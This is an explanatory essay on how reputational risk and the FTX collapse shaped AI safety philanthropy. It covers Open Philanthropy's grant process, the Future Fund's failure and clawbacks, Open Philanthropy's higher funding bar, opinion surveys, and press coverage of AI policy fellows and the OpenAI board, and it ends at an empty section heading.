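# Reputational Risk Aversion among AI Safety Donors after the FTX Collapse

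## Who paid for AI safety work before FTX failed, and what a gift can cost the giver

AI safety is a field that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes technical research, such as methods for making AI systems do what their designers intend, and policy work, such as proposals for testing powerful models before release. Companies and universities do part of this work. Charities and small independent groups do much of the rest, and most of them depend on donations. In 2022 a handful of rich people gave most of that money. That November, one of the largest sources disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt.

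When a few donors support a field, controversial work may lose its funding if those donors become cautious. Some work that may be useful is also awkward to be associated with, such as a protest outside a company, a campaign for a strict law, or research on a subject that strikes outsiders as bizarre. If a dozen foundations of similar size paid for AI safety, a group that lost one of them could go to the others, but a group that loses the field's one main donor may have nowhere else to go.

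### How a grant reached an organisation in 2022

The largest source of money for AI safety work before FTX failed was the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They founded Good Ventures, a private foundation in San Francisco, in 2011, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and relies on advice from GiveWell, which looks for outstanding charities, and Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants on subjects from malaria to farm animals to AI. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Tuna was its president and later its chair, so one of the two donors also helped to lead their adviser. Alexander Berger became joint chief executive with its co-founder Holden Karnofsky in mid-2021, and has run the organisation alone since March 2023.

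An Open Philanthropy grant usually began with a programme officer, an employee who specialised in one field. *Our Grantmaking So Far*, which Helen Toner wrote in the organisation's early years while she managed the process, describes the steps. The officer heard about a project, or went looking for one, and collected basic information on what the money would pay for, who else might fund it and what could go wrong. If colleagues agreed, the officer could tell the applicant that Open Philanthropy had a "strong interest", and the two worked out the details. The officer then needed approval from senior staff before recommending the grant. By 2022 Open Philanthropy also ran open calls, through which individuals and small projects could apply directly.

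Under what Toner called the 50/40/10 rule, at least half of an Open Philanthropy officer's grantmaking had to go to grants whose case senior staff understood and accepted. Up to 40% could go to grants that senior staff could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10% was at the officer's discretion, though Open Philanthropy kept some basic checks against grants that would create risks for the organisation itself. Toner added the rule to her account in March 2017, so these checks were routine more than five years before FTX failed.

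Open Philanthropy generally sent a formal recommendation to an outside partner, such as Good Ventures, rather than paying the grant itself. The partner carried out legal checks and decided whether to fund the grant. This stage typically took about a month, but might take several if the grant involved lobbying. The result then appeared in public records. For April 2022, Good Ventures lists $1,008,127 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for SERI MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The same page of the database also lists $554,000 for farm animal welfare in Italy.

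Good Ventures could legally refuse a grant, but it hardly ever did. Of the roughly 200 grants that Open Philanthropy conditionally approved in 2016, over 98% went ahead, and the few others stopped because the applicants wanted to cancel or postpone. The figure is old, but Open Philanthropy was still using it as its example in 2023 or later. A former grantee who argued with Open Philanthropy staff on a public forum in late 2024 also remembered Good Ventures turning down almost nothing.

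The two sides differed over what an applicant could conclude from this. Until late 2023, the grantee had understood from staff that Open Philanthropy would very rarely turn down a grant that most of its staff thought much better than average. If so, a rejected applicant could take the decision as a judgment of the proposal's merits. A staff member who handled AI policy grants replied that Open Philanthropy had never worked this way, because colleagues often disagreed about individual grants and did not settle them by majority vote.

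A low refusal rate at the last step is weak evidence that the donors had no strong preferences, because their preferences could influence grants much earlier. An older wording of Open Philanthropy's 50/40/10 rule had "Holden and Cari" where the later text has "senior staff", so Tuna's view of a grant could count before anybody sent a recommendation to the foundation she had co-founded. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, acknowledged that the spread of grants across causes had never perfectly reflected what Open Philanthropy's leaders would have recommended without constraints. If staff expected the donors to dislike a project, they might never propose it, and no grants database would show the omission.

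### The other large funders

The Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the FTX Foundation, opened in late February 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund* (FTX Future Fund) set out a plan to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) reported that by the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million.

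Much of that speed came from regranting. The fund gave more than a hundred outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and it approved most of their suggestions within 72 hours. Staff screened the suggestions mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community around the fund. This procedure was much lighter than Open Philanthropy's, and regranting reached people whom the fund's own staff would not have found. Beckstead and colleagues thought the screening might also have stopped some worthwhile grants, where staff were unsure about the downsides and chose caution.

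The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", organises applications and assessments, and the donors decide what to give. Tallinn also let outsiders choose where some of his money went. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that he had $200,000 of Tallinn's money to direct to charities more or less as he saw fit.

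SFF's unusual main procedure affects how the fund treats controversial applicants. Five or six assessors, whom SFF calls recommenders, each estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation. The donor separately decides how far to defer to each recommender. Software combines these inputs into proposed amounts, which the donor can adjust. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022) explains that the system favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that all of them want. A recommender can publicly disown a grant, which SFF then marks with an asterisk. In the first half of 2022, SFF marked one such grant, $100,000 to the Earth Law Center, but still recommended it (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). A controversial applicant to SFF needed one enthusiastic recommender and a donor willing to listen to that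 person, while at Open Philanthropy the same applicant usually needed the support of a programme officer and then of the officer's seniors.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by Stephen McAleese, has the best available comparison of what these funders spent on AI safety. He went through their grant databases and counted spending on work aimed at reducing risks from advanced AI. The table shows his 2022 estimates alongside the funders' giving to all causes.

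| Funder | Main source of money | AI safety, 2022 | All causes, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Moskovitz and Tuna | about $73 million | over $650 million |
| Future Fund | FTX | about $32 million (February to August) | about $132 million (to June) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn | about $7 million | about $16 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Individual donors and Open Philanthropy | about $5 million | about $10 million |

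The four AI safety figures total about $117 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for 62% of that and the Future Fund for 27%. Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy's share is 86%. This slightly understates the dependence on Open Philanthropy, which also provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals, with a median of $23,000.

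These are rough numbers. Open Philanthropy often pays for several years at once, so its annual totals vary widely, and the Future Fund may never have paid some of the grants it announced. McAleese's estimates also leave out the money both funders spent on recruiting and training people through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of those people went on to work on AI safety. Tallinn gave more than the SFF line suggests. *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* puts his grants to all causes, through SFF and otherwise, at $23 million. He had promised at least $19.9 million, an amount he had tied to the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, so a fall in crypto prices could shrink his commitment too.

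McAleese guessed that four AI companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, also spent the equivalent of $32 million a year on their own safety teams, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This added to the funding for technical research but did little for groups that wanted to campaign against those companies or have the government restrain them. Funding for controversial work was therefore probably more concentrated than the general figures show.

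AI safety work could hardly do without Good Ventures, but it was a modest part of the donor's giving. In 2023 Good Ventures paid for $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and about $4 million of others. AI safety made up only about a ninth of what Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022. An embarrassment over one AI grant could therefore also affect a much larger body of work on health, science and animals.

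Open Philanthropy also had less to give, because its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022 as share prices fell, according to Berger in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. More rejections after FTX would therefore not be enough to show greater caution, since a funder with less money will reject more applicants even if it is no more worried about its reputation.

### What a gift costs besides money

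A grant has a *non-financial cost* when it takes something other than money from the donor: attention, peace of mind, political influence or standing. *Reputational risk* is the chance of one such cost, a loss of standing for the donor or for people and organisations linked to the donor.

Suppose a foundation gives $300,000 to a small institute that drafts AI laws. The grant involves lobbying, so lawyers spend weeks on it, and the institute's two directors quarrel and keep calling the foundation to ask it to take sides. The foundation's staff lose time and sleep even if no outsider hears of the grant. Suppose instead that the institute runs smoothly, but one director has written something offensive and a newspaper names the foundation as the institute's funder. The foundation's reputation suffers even if its staff spent no time on the grant, and the reputation of a malaria charity it also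 supports may suffer too.

A gift can take up a donor's attention and damage their reputation, and these problems have different remedies. More staff can take over the telephone calls, but they can do much less about bad press, because readers will connect the grant with the donor whoever handled it. Anonymity protects the donor's name for as long as the secret holds, but it saves no attention. When a donor gives "cost" as the reason for leaving an area, it therefore matters whether they mean attention or reputation. Outsiders tend to assume they mean reputation, because it is easier to see.

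### Working with decision-makers and pressing them from outside

*Inside work* means working with the officials and companies that make decisions about AI. An expert may brief a ministry, help a standards body design tests or advise a company on its safety rules. *Outside work* means pressuring the same officials and companies through public campaigns, protests, lawsuits or open criticism. Many organisations do both, and lobbying can be either, depending on whether it happens in a quiet meeting or a public fight.

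Outside work generally exposes a donor to more reputational risk, partly because it has to be visible to succeed. A reporter who covers a successful protest is likely to ask who paid for it. Outside work also makes opponents, who may find it easier to attack a billionaire backer than the argument. The donor has little control over what the campaigners say, especially if the grant is for general support, which lets them decide how to spend it. A donor who funds both kinds of work can also damage one with the other. If a campaign group insults a senator, the senator's staff may stop returning calls from a researcher with the same funder.

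Inside work also carries reputational risk. Paying for experts who work closely with officials can look like buying influence, and the discretion that makes such work effective looks bad once someone writes about it publicly.

A donor may also prefer inside work for reasons unrelated to reputation. The Open Philanthropy staff member who handled AI policy grants argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, including export controls on chips and companies' safety policies, came from people who had worked for years mostly out of sight. This staff member still wanted people with the starkest views of AI risk to argue for them loudly, but thought public argument was perhaps necessary and far from sufficient. Berger, looking back on 2024, wondered whether avoidable oversteps by safety advocates had helped provoke the backlash against AI regulation. A donor could share that worry about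 harm to the cause without caring what the public thought of him. Either motive could therefore lead a donor to fund many policy institutes and few protest groups.

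## November 2022 to 2023: the FTX bankruptcy and its effect on AI safety money

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw more money than it could pay out. A jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. AI safety groups lost funding as soon as FTX collapsed, because its Future Fund closed. Their reputations may also have suffered, because many had ties to effective altruism and Bankman-Fried had been the movement's most famous donor.

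Either loss could make the remaining donors stricter, but about different proposals. Donors short of money will reject the proposals that promise the least good per dollar, while donors who fear embarrassment will reject proposals that might embarrass them, including some that promise a great deal of good.

### The grants that FTX could no longer pay

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November. In an open letter, which Fortune (2022) reported the next day, they wrote that they were "devastated" because the fund would apparently be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. They also had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind it. On 14 November, Fortune (2022) described the status of all the fund's grants as unclear.

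How much money was promised but never paid is still uncertain. Beckstead and colleagues reported about $132 million of grants and investments in mid-2022, without separating money already paid from money still owed. They expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon. They had also set aside over $100 million for regrantors, who had used only about $31 million of it by mid-June. The fund then operated for more than four months before it failed. McAleese's estimate for AI safety alone stops in August.

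Many of the people who depended on this money were individuals or new projects. Regrantors had proposed 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants up to June, and those 60 totalled about $11 million. One of the largest regrants was $5 million for Ought, which was building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Another $490,000 went to a summer programme that taught machine learning and AI safety to up to 100 students. The fund also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research and study, mainly in AI safety. If a grant fails, a university can usually keep paying a researcher for a few months, but someone who has left a job because of a promised grant may have no such support.

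The field also lost money that many people had expected, although it had never been promised. According to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), Open Philanthropy had predicted before the collapse that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks, which include dangers from AI and pandemics. Without the fund, Open Philanthropy's estimate of future philanthropy in those areas fell by more than half. The expected amount far exceeded what the fund had paid out and had influenced Open Philanthropy's own plans.

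### How an estate takes a gift back

Grantees who already had FTX's money could not be sure of keeping it. When a US company goes bankrupt, its managers or a trustee must recover as much as is practical for the creditors, who in FTX's case were largely its customers. They can demand that recipients return money the company paid out before it failed, which is called a *clawback*. Whatever they recover becomes part of the bankruptcy estate, along with what the company still owns.

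The estate's lawyers look through payments from the years before the bankruptcy for ones they can reverse. Federal law generally lets them go back two years, and state law often allows longer. They can try to reverse a payment if the company made it to defraud creditors, or if the company was insolvent and received too little in return. A supplier who acted honestly and delivered goods of fair value has a good defence. A charity has a weaker one, even if it knew nothing about the fraud, because a gift normally brings the giver nothing of equal value.

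The lawyers then usually send a letter demanding repayment. The recipient can pay, negotiate or refuse, and the estate can sue a recipient who refuses. The court appointed an independent examiner in March 2024, and *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post from that year, relays the examiner's account of how FTX's lawyers handled this process. The lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations from FTX companies. They pursued the largest first, then the next-largest, and then worked with a second law firm on smaller ones. They concluded that pursuing the very smallest would probably cost more than it recovered. By the time of the examiner's report, they had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing any of them.

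Recipients of small sums could not safely assume that the estate would leave them alone. The post's author knew of many people and groups that had received a letter despite getting less than $50,000 in funding. Up to June 2022, 119 of the Future Fund's 262 grants and investments were below that amount, though they totaled only about $2 million. The author also urged readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see any comments they posted, which gave grantees a reason not to discuss their position in public.

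The largest documented repayment to the FTX estate by an effective altruist organisation came from Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States that legally housed several projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers service 80,000 Hours. In late 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

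The British charity's part was $4,246,503.16, according to the Charity Commission's inquiry report, which *Habryka's Quick takes* quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum. That leaves about $22.5 million for the American charity. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024) reported that the Commission, the British charity's regulator, was still investigating it when it publicly confirmed the payment. The Commission took no part in the settlement talks. The charity decided to settle after taking independent legal advice, and told the Commission afterwards.

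A claim of this kind can also put off new donors, who may fear that their gifts will go to FTX's creditors instead of the charity's work. Effective Ventures assured them that this would not happen, saying the settlement money had come either from FTX or from donors who knew and approved of its use. The organisation had hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. After dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders could not judge what lesser wrongdoing its leaders might have suspected.

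Effective Ventures then tightened its checks on donors and decided to split its projects into independent organisations over one to two years. While they shared a legal entity, one large claim could threaten them all. The FTX estate also pursued the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong.

### Open Philanthropy's pause and higher bar

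Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but within days of the collapse it paused most new "longtermist" funding commitments. Karnofsky, then its joint chief executive, announced the pause on 10 November in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. Longtermist grants were meant to improve the long-run future, and covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Karnofsky hoped the pause would last about a month. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy would honour its existing commitments and could still make urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet a higher standard.

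Karnofsky gave several reasons for expecting to raise Open Philanthropy's standard for funding proposals. It would have to choose among more proposals if FTX's grantees sought funding from it. Its available capital had shrunk as stocks fell, particularly Meta, Facebook's parent company. The longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's spending rate had both been growing, and he expected them to keep growing. None of these reasons concerned reputation, but Karnofsky wrote the post before the scale of the scandal was clear. He added three days later that fraud now looked very likely.

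Later that month, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited grantees affected by FTX's collapse to apply for help. Those who had not received some or all of a promised grant could apply if their work fell within Open Philanthropy's longtermist areas. So could those who had received FTX money and wanted to set it aside for creditors or depositors, though Open Philanthropy warned that it had not decided how to treat such requests. It later funded some of these groups, so it was taking on new grantees while becoming more selective.

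The pause ended around the turn of the year. Karnofsky (2023) explained how Open Philanthropy had set the new bar in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff first ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. The ranking combined rough estimates of impact with the grantmakers' intuitions, and staff then divided it into tiers.

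Staff then worked out how much they could afford. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund that spends about 8% of its starting capital annually runs out in roughly 20 years. One that spends about 5.5% lasts roughly 50 years, and one that spends a little under 5% never runs out. Staff used the 20-to-50-year range as a guide and looked at what each cut-off would cost. They decided to fund everything in the fourth tier or better, and to fund fifth-tier grants only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

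About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had given to longtermist work in those 18 months would have met the new standard outright, and another 30% would have fallen into the conditional fifth tier. Karnofsky's best estimate was that 55% would have qualified, so much of the work that had recently won funding would now be rejected. Yet he expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked another funder. Total spending would therefore be a poor measure of whether Open Philanthropy had become more cautious, since it could reject far more applicants and still give away as much as before.

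Some readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish the ranked list, and several grantees offered to have their own tiers made public. Others objected that people would treat a judgment on one grant as a judgment on the whole organisation. Without the list, outsiders could not check whether controversial projects had dropped further than uncontroversial ones. A commenter who worked at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, wrote that the uncertainty made its staff more hesitant to launch projects that would need funding from Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams. Applicants could therefore become more cautious even if Open Philanthropy was considering only its budget.

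### Falling assets as a rival explanation

Open Philanthropy's spending on global health is a useful comparison because the FTX scandal had much less to do with malaria or vaccines. In mid-2022, months before FTX failed, Open Philanthropy adjusted its funding bar for global health and wellbeing because the stock market was falling. Berger reported that it gave $350 million to GiveWell's recommended charities that year, down from a tentative plan of $500 million. The bar eventually roughly doubled. A fall in assets was therefore enough to make Open Philanthropy much stricter, even without a scandal.

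With less capital and more applicants, Open Philanthropy had to raise its bar for grants. But the end of the Future Fund also left better AI safety projects without support. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the benefit of grants in a field rises with the logarithm of the field's total funding, so halving the funding doubles the value of the next dollar. By this reasoning, the loss of the Future Fund strengthened the case for shifting money towards catastrophic risks. Berger announced in March 2024 that Open Philanthropy would try to roughly double its spending on them over the next few years while keeping the higher bar.

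By then Open Philanthropy's assets had recovered about half their losses and stood roughly 25% below their level at the end of 2021. If the fall in assets had been the only reason for the higher funding bar, the bar might have come down somewhat. Its persistence does not prove that donors feared bad press, because competition for each dollar had also grown. Open Philanthropy estimated that the number of fundable projects had increased by around 50% a year. Berger also wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some FTX-era grantmaking, which a careful funder might want to do even without the risk of bad press.

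*Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX*, a 2023 forum post collecting several of Karnofsky's reflections, provides more direct evidence that the scandal itself made Open Philanthropy's leaders cautious. Before the collapse, Karnofsky had been moving towards faster and less guarded grantmaking, partly because people around FTX seemed to be succeeding with it and the Future Fund's regranting had produced few visible problems. Afterwards, he thought the case for caution was strong, partly because effective altruism was now "enough in the spotlight, and controversial enough" that further trouble would do more damage.

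Karnofsky also regretted having treated Bankman-Fried as somebody else's problem. Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with FTX, but Karnofsky now thought that Bankman-Fried's growing association with effective altruism should have raised the question of whether to keep a public distance. He suggested that Open Philanthropy might do well to become more conservative about funding or associating with people who could turn out to be bad actors. This suggestion is plainly about reputation, but it is also about harm. FTX's customers had lost money, and a funder might want to avoid the next such case even if it could stay anonymous.

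Karnofsky had come to see efforts to recruit people into effective altruism as less valuable, because one of their biggest apparent successes now looked like a source of harm. This had been a factor in the recent ranking of grants, and so in the new bar. At least for community building, the ranking reflected a lesson from FTX as well as a smaller budget. Karnofsky called the wider turn towards caution "fairly moderate" and did not expect a dramatic, visible change in Open Philanthropy's grants.

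Berger was more specific about reputation when discussing Wytham Abbey, a large event venue near Oxford. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for it when FTX was making huge commitments and money seemed plentiful. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell the building. Berger said the purchase would not have met the higher bar for funding, but that this alone would not have made it a serious mistake. Berger regretted failing to see how an "effective altruist castle" could become a symbol of hypocrisy and damage people who had nothing to do with it. As Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger now wanted a higher bar for anything that might look "profligate or irresponsible" at the expense of communities linked to it.

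Berger also warned that fear for its reputation could leave an organisation unable to decide anything, and still wanted room for large bets that might fail embarrassingly. So money and the greater number of applicants can account for most of the tightening in early 2023. The leaders' stated concerns about reputation were narrower, covering conspicuous spending, recruitment into the movement and risky associates. They did not mention technical AI research or campaigns for regulation, though caution about associates could affect people working in either.

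### What opinion surveys found

*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 round-up of studies of the general public, university students and people within the movement, found little overall change in how any of these groups felt about effective altruism. Donors would have had good reason to fear being connected with the movement if FTX had ruined its name with the general public, but the surveys do not show such broad damage. Most people, including most of those in more elite groups, had never heard of effective altruism, and most of those who had did not know of FTX. Among people who had heard of FTX, attitudes to effective altruism did seem to have worsened.

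People inside the movement were more troubled. In December 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism to survey them. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that the crisis had given about half of the respondents concerns about the community and its norms, its central organisations, or those organisations' leaders. Average satisfaction with the community fell by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale but remained positive.

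*Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, a follow-up that Rethink Priorities published in March 2024, showed that the concerns remained. Trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism was slightly lower than in December 2022. Among respondents, 46% at least somewhat agreed that the community should change more than it already had because of FTX, while 26% disagreed. In response to another question, 41% at least somewhat agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum, and 22% disagreed.

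These results may be skewed. The more engaged members of a movement are more likely to answer its surveys, and the crisis may have prompted unhappy people to take part. Those who had already left were probably missing, which would make the damage look smaller. Rethink Priorities also has ties to the movement. It has done research that Open Philanthropy commissioned, and it ran the first survey with one of the movement's central organisations. Still, it is plausible that the crisis had little effect on a public that barely knew of the movement and more on people who followed it closely.

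A general survey is also a poor measure of the reputation that matters most to a large donor. A billionaire who funds AI policy depends on the opinions of a few hundred legislators, journalists, officials and other rich people. If fifty of them became hostile, the national average would hardly change. A donor could therefore use the surveys to rule out a collapse in public opinion, but not to learn how FTX affected the opinions of the people he had to deal with.

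Effective altruism's funders reacted strongly, and their views changed more than the public's. Within days, Moskovitz tweeted that the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that "Either is bad" (Fortune, 2022). By 2023 Karnofsky thought the movement's brand was poor for reaching the wider public because it seemed self-righteous and, in his word, "punchable". In 2024 Berger planned to seek a little more independence from the community and its brand, which Open Philanthropy could not control and did not want to.

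### Moskovitz on FTX in 2024

Moskovitz returned to the subject in June 2024, in an online discussion of Open Philanthropy's announcement that Good Ventures would stop funding some kinds of work. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued that a new large donor should set up a separate institution, because anything the donor funded through Open Philanthropy would still reflect on Good Ventures. Moskovitz doubted that separation would be enough, since having another foundation in the field, like FTX's, had not protected him from reputational risk. He wrote that outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's [Sam Bankman-Fried's] worldview".

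This claim is surprising because the two men's foundations were separate. Open Philanthropy had taken no money from FTX, and Moskovitz had publicly criticised Bankman-Fried almost as soon as the exchange failed. If he was right, a donor could share the blame for another donor's conduct simply because both supported the same causes.

He also wrote that when FTX arrived, "it felt like plurality was happening", and that when it vanished he became fixated again on how few donors there were. He had never thought two big funders were enough, but he had seen the second as a sign of momentum. The idea that "Tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true to him. In the same discussion, Moskovitz wrote that the movement had become less and less appealing to other funders as his own giving spread into areas he felt less sure about, and that he believed the two were related.

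Moskovitz's comments are good evidence of what he believed, because he was one of the two people whose money was at stake and he brought up FTX's effect on his reputation without being asked. They are weaker evidence of what outsiders thought, since he did not say who had associated him with Bankman-Fried or how this had harmed him. The surveys make it unlikely that he meant ordinary Americans, most of whom had probably heard of neither him nor effective altruism. He may have meant journalists, politicians or other wealthy people, and surveys of the public could not show whether he was right about them.

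The comments have further limits as evidence of cause. Moskovitz wrote them more than a year and a half after the bankruptcy, while arguing about cuts he had already made. By then, reporters had begun to investigate effective altruist money in AI policy, and he was also worried about retribution for his political work in the United States. These later pressures could have affected how he remembered FTX. He did not name any grant he had refused because of the collapse, and he objected when readers reduced his reasons for the cuts to public relations.

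The comments also suggest two ways FTX could have made him cautious. The first is guilt by association, which depends on the scandal. The second is the burden of being nearly the only large donor, which would have followed even if FTX had gone bankrupt honestly, since AI safety would still have lost its second-largest funder. More large donors would relieve that burden but would do less about guilt by association, because any of them might cause a similar scandal.

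## 2023 to mid-2024: press coverage of effective altruist money in AI policy

After FTX failed, reporters who had been tracing its donations began to look at the rest of effective altruism's money, most of which came from Good Ventures. By June 2024 they had written about the movement's leaders, its property, its influence in Washington and the speakers at events linked to it. Some stories were about grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, and others were about people whom readers might connect with Moskovitz and Tuna whether or not the couple had funded them.

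Even an inaccurate story can damage a donor's reputation. But if the reporting was sound, a donor who became more cautious may have been responding to a real problem with the grants as well as to bad publicity.

### The warnings about Bankman-Fried

In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried began warning the movement's leaders about him in 2018. They warned the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund. They also warned Karnofsky, so the story also involved Open Philanthropy.

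The warnings followed a split at Alameda Research, the trading firm Bankman-Fried started before FTX. At a meeting in April 2018, four executives offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he stayed. He stayed, and they left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. TIME had seen the document they prepared for the meeting, which accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers. It had also seen an email in which a senior figure in the movement described raising the matter with MacAskill, who had called it "rumor".

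The documents are good evidence that colleagues distrusted Bankman-Fried and that MacAskill heard about it. The evidence of how the leaders responded is weaker because it comes largely from anonymous sources and one named former engineer, a close friend of a woman who had raised the alarm. None of the sources said they had reported a specific crime or foreseen the fraud. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions during an ongoing independent investigation, and Karnofsky did not reply to TIME's list of questions.

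People in the movement did not dismiss the article. A commenter in *TIME article discussion* found no major misrepresentations in it, but thought the magazine's earlier story about sexual harassment in the movement had relied on fringe cases and left out action taken against the accused. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* draws on first-hand experience of the events to give a more favourable account of Bankman-Fried, and suggests that the reporter may have chosen the harshest quotations.

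### AI fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon, Politico's reporter on technology lobbying, began a series on Open Philanthropy and the groups around it in AI policy. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles* lists the series. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the main story in Fortune: Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows were placed by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical knowledge for work in government.

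Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three main allies in this, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that was considering licences for AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the defence, state and homeland security departments.

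Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. The New American, a partisan magazine, drew on Politico's reporting in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, which relays a sharper version of this criticism from the AI researcher Deborah Raji. She argued that a licensing system would entrench firms in Open Philanthropy's network because only a few large companies could cope with it.

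The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which, as Lazzaro noted, lets non-profits pay fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. The funding was also public. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists $2,869,940 in January 2022 for fellowships in AI and biosecurity policy, under Open Philanthropy's name. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts Open Philanthropy's seed funding for Horizon at $2.9 million. Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is fair only in that few people in Washington would have thought to check a foundation's grants database.

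Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that Horizon was a separate organisation. According to The New American, he said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Even if he was right, Open Philanthropy had funded the programme from the start and could decline to renew the money, so critics could reasonably worry about its influence without evidence that it had told any fellow what to do.

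Berger gave a fuller answer in March 2024. He called the scepticism understandable, welcomed hard questions about the incentives of everyone in the debate and said he wanted other funders to join. He also listed disagreements among grantees. One had found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while RAND, another grantee, had found that current models did not raise the risk of a biological attack. A researcher at one think tank opposed the Biden administration's export controls on chips, while researchers at another supported them.

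These examples count against the idea that Open Philanthropy bought a single opinion. But the critics in Politico's coverage had also objected to the choice of subject, and people who disagree about whether AI could help make a bioweapon are still discussing bioweapons rather than, say, biased hiring software. Open Philanthropy could not have satisfied that objection without changing its priorities, because the work the critics objected to was central to what it wanted to fund.

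Such coverage could also harm the fellows' own prospects. Ozzie Gooen, who often writes about how the movement is run, had heard several reports of people losing out on AI policy jobs because of their history in effective altruism. These reports are second-hand, but if they are accurate, publicity was making quiet work inside government harder, and a donor could have wanted to avoid publicity for that reason alone.

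### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Two of the four directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators described the episode as the movement's attempt to halt a company it thought dangerous.

The board said instead that it fired Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it, and it did not mention effective altruism or a safety dispute. Toner later said that the directors could no longer believe what he told them. She had ties to the movement, but this does not establish why four directors, two of whom had no such ties, voted to remove him.

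The financial connection dated from 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI and Karnofsky took a seat on the board as part of the grant. Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. She was by then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. A reporter could therefore accurately connect Moskovitz's fortune to the board, although Moskovitz had no vote on it. A few months after the affair, Moskovitz cited it as an example of how hard it is to remove a powerful person without a "smoking gun".

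### The manor house near Oxford

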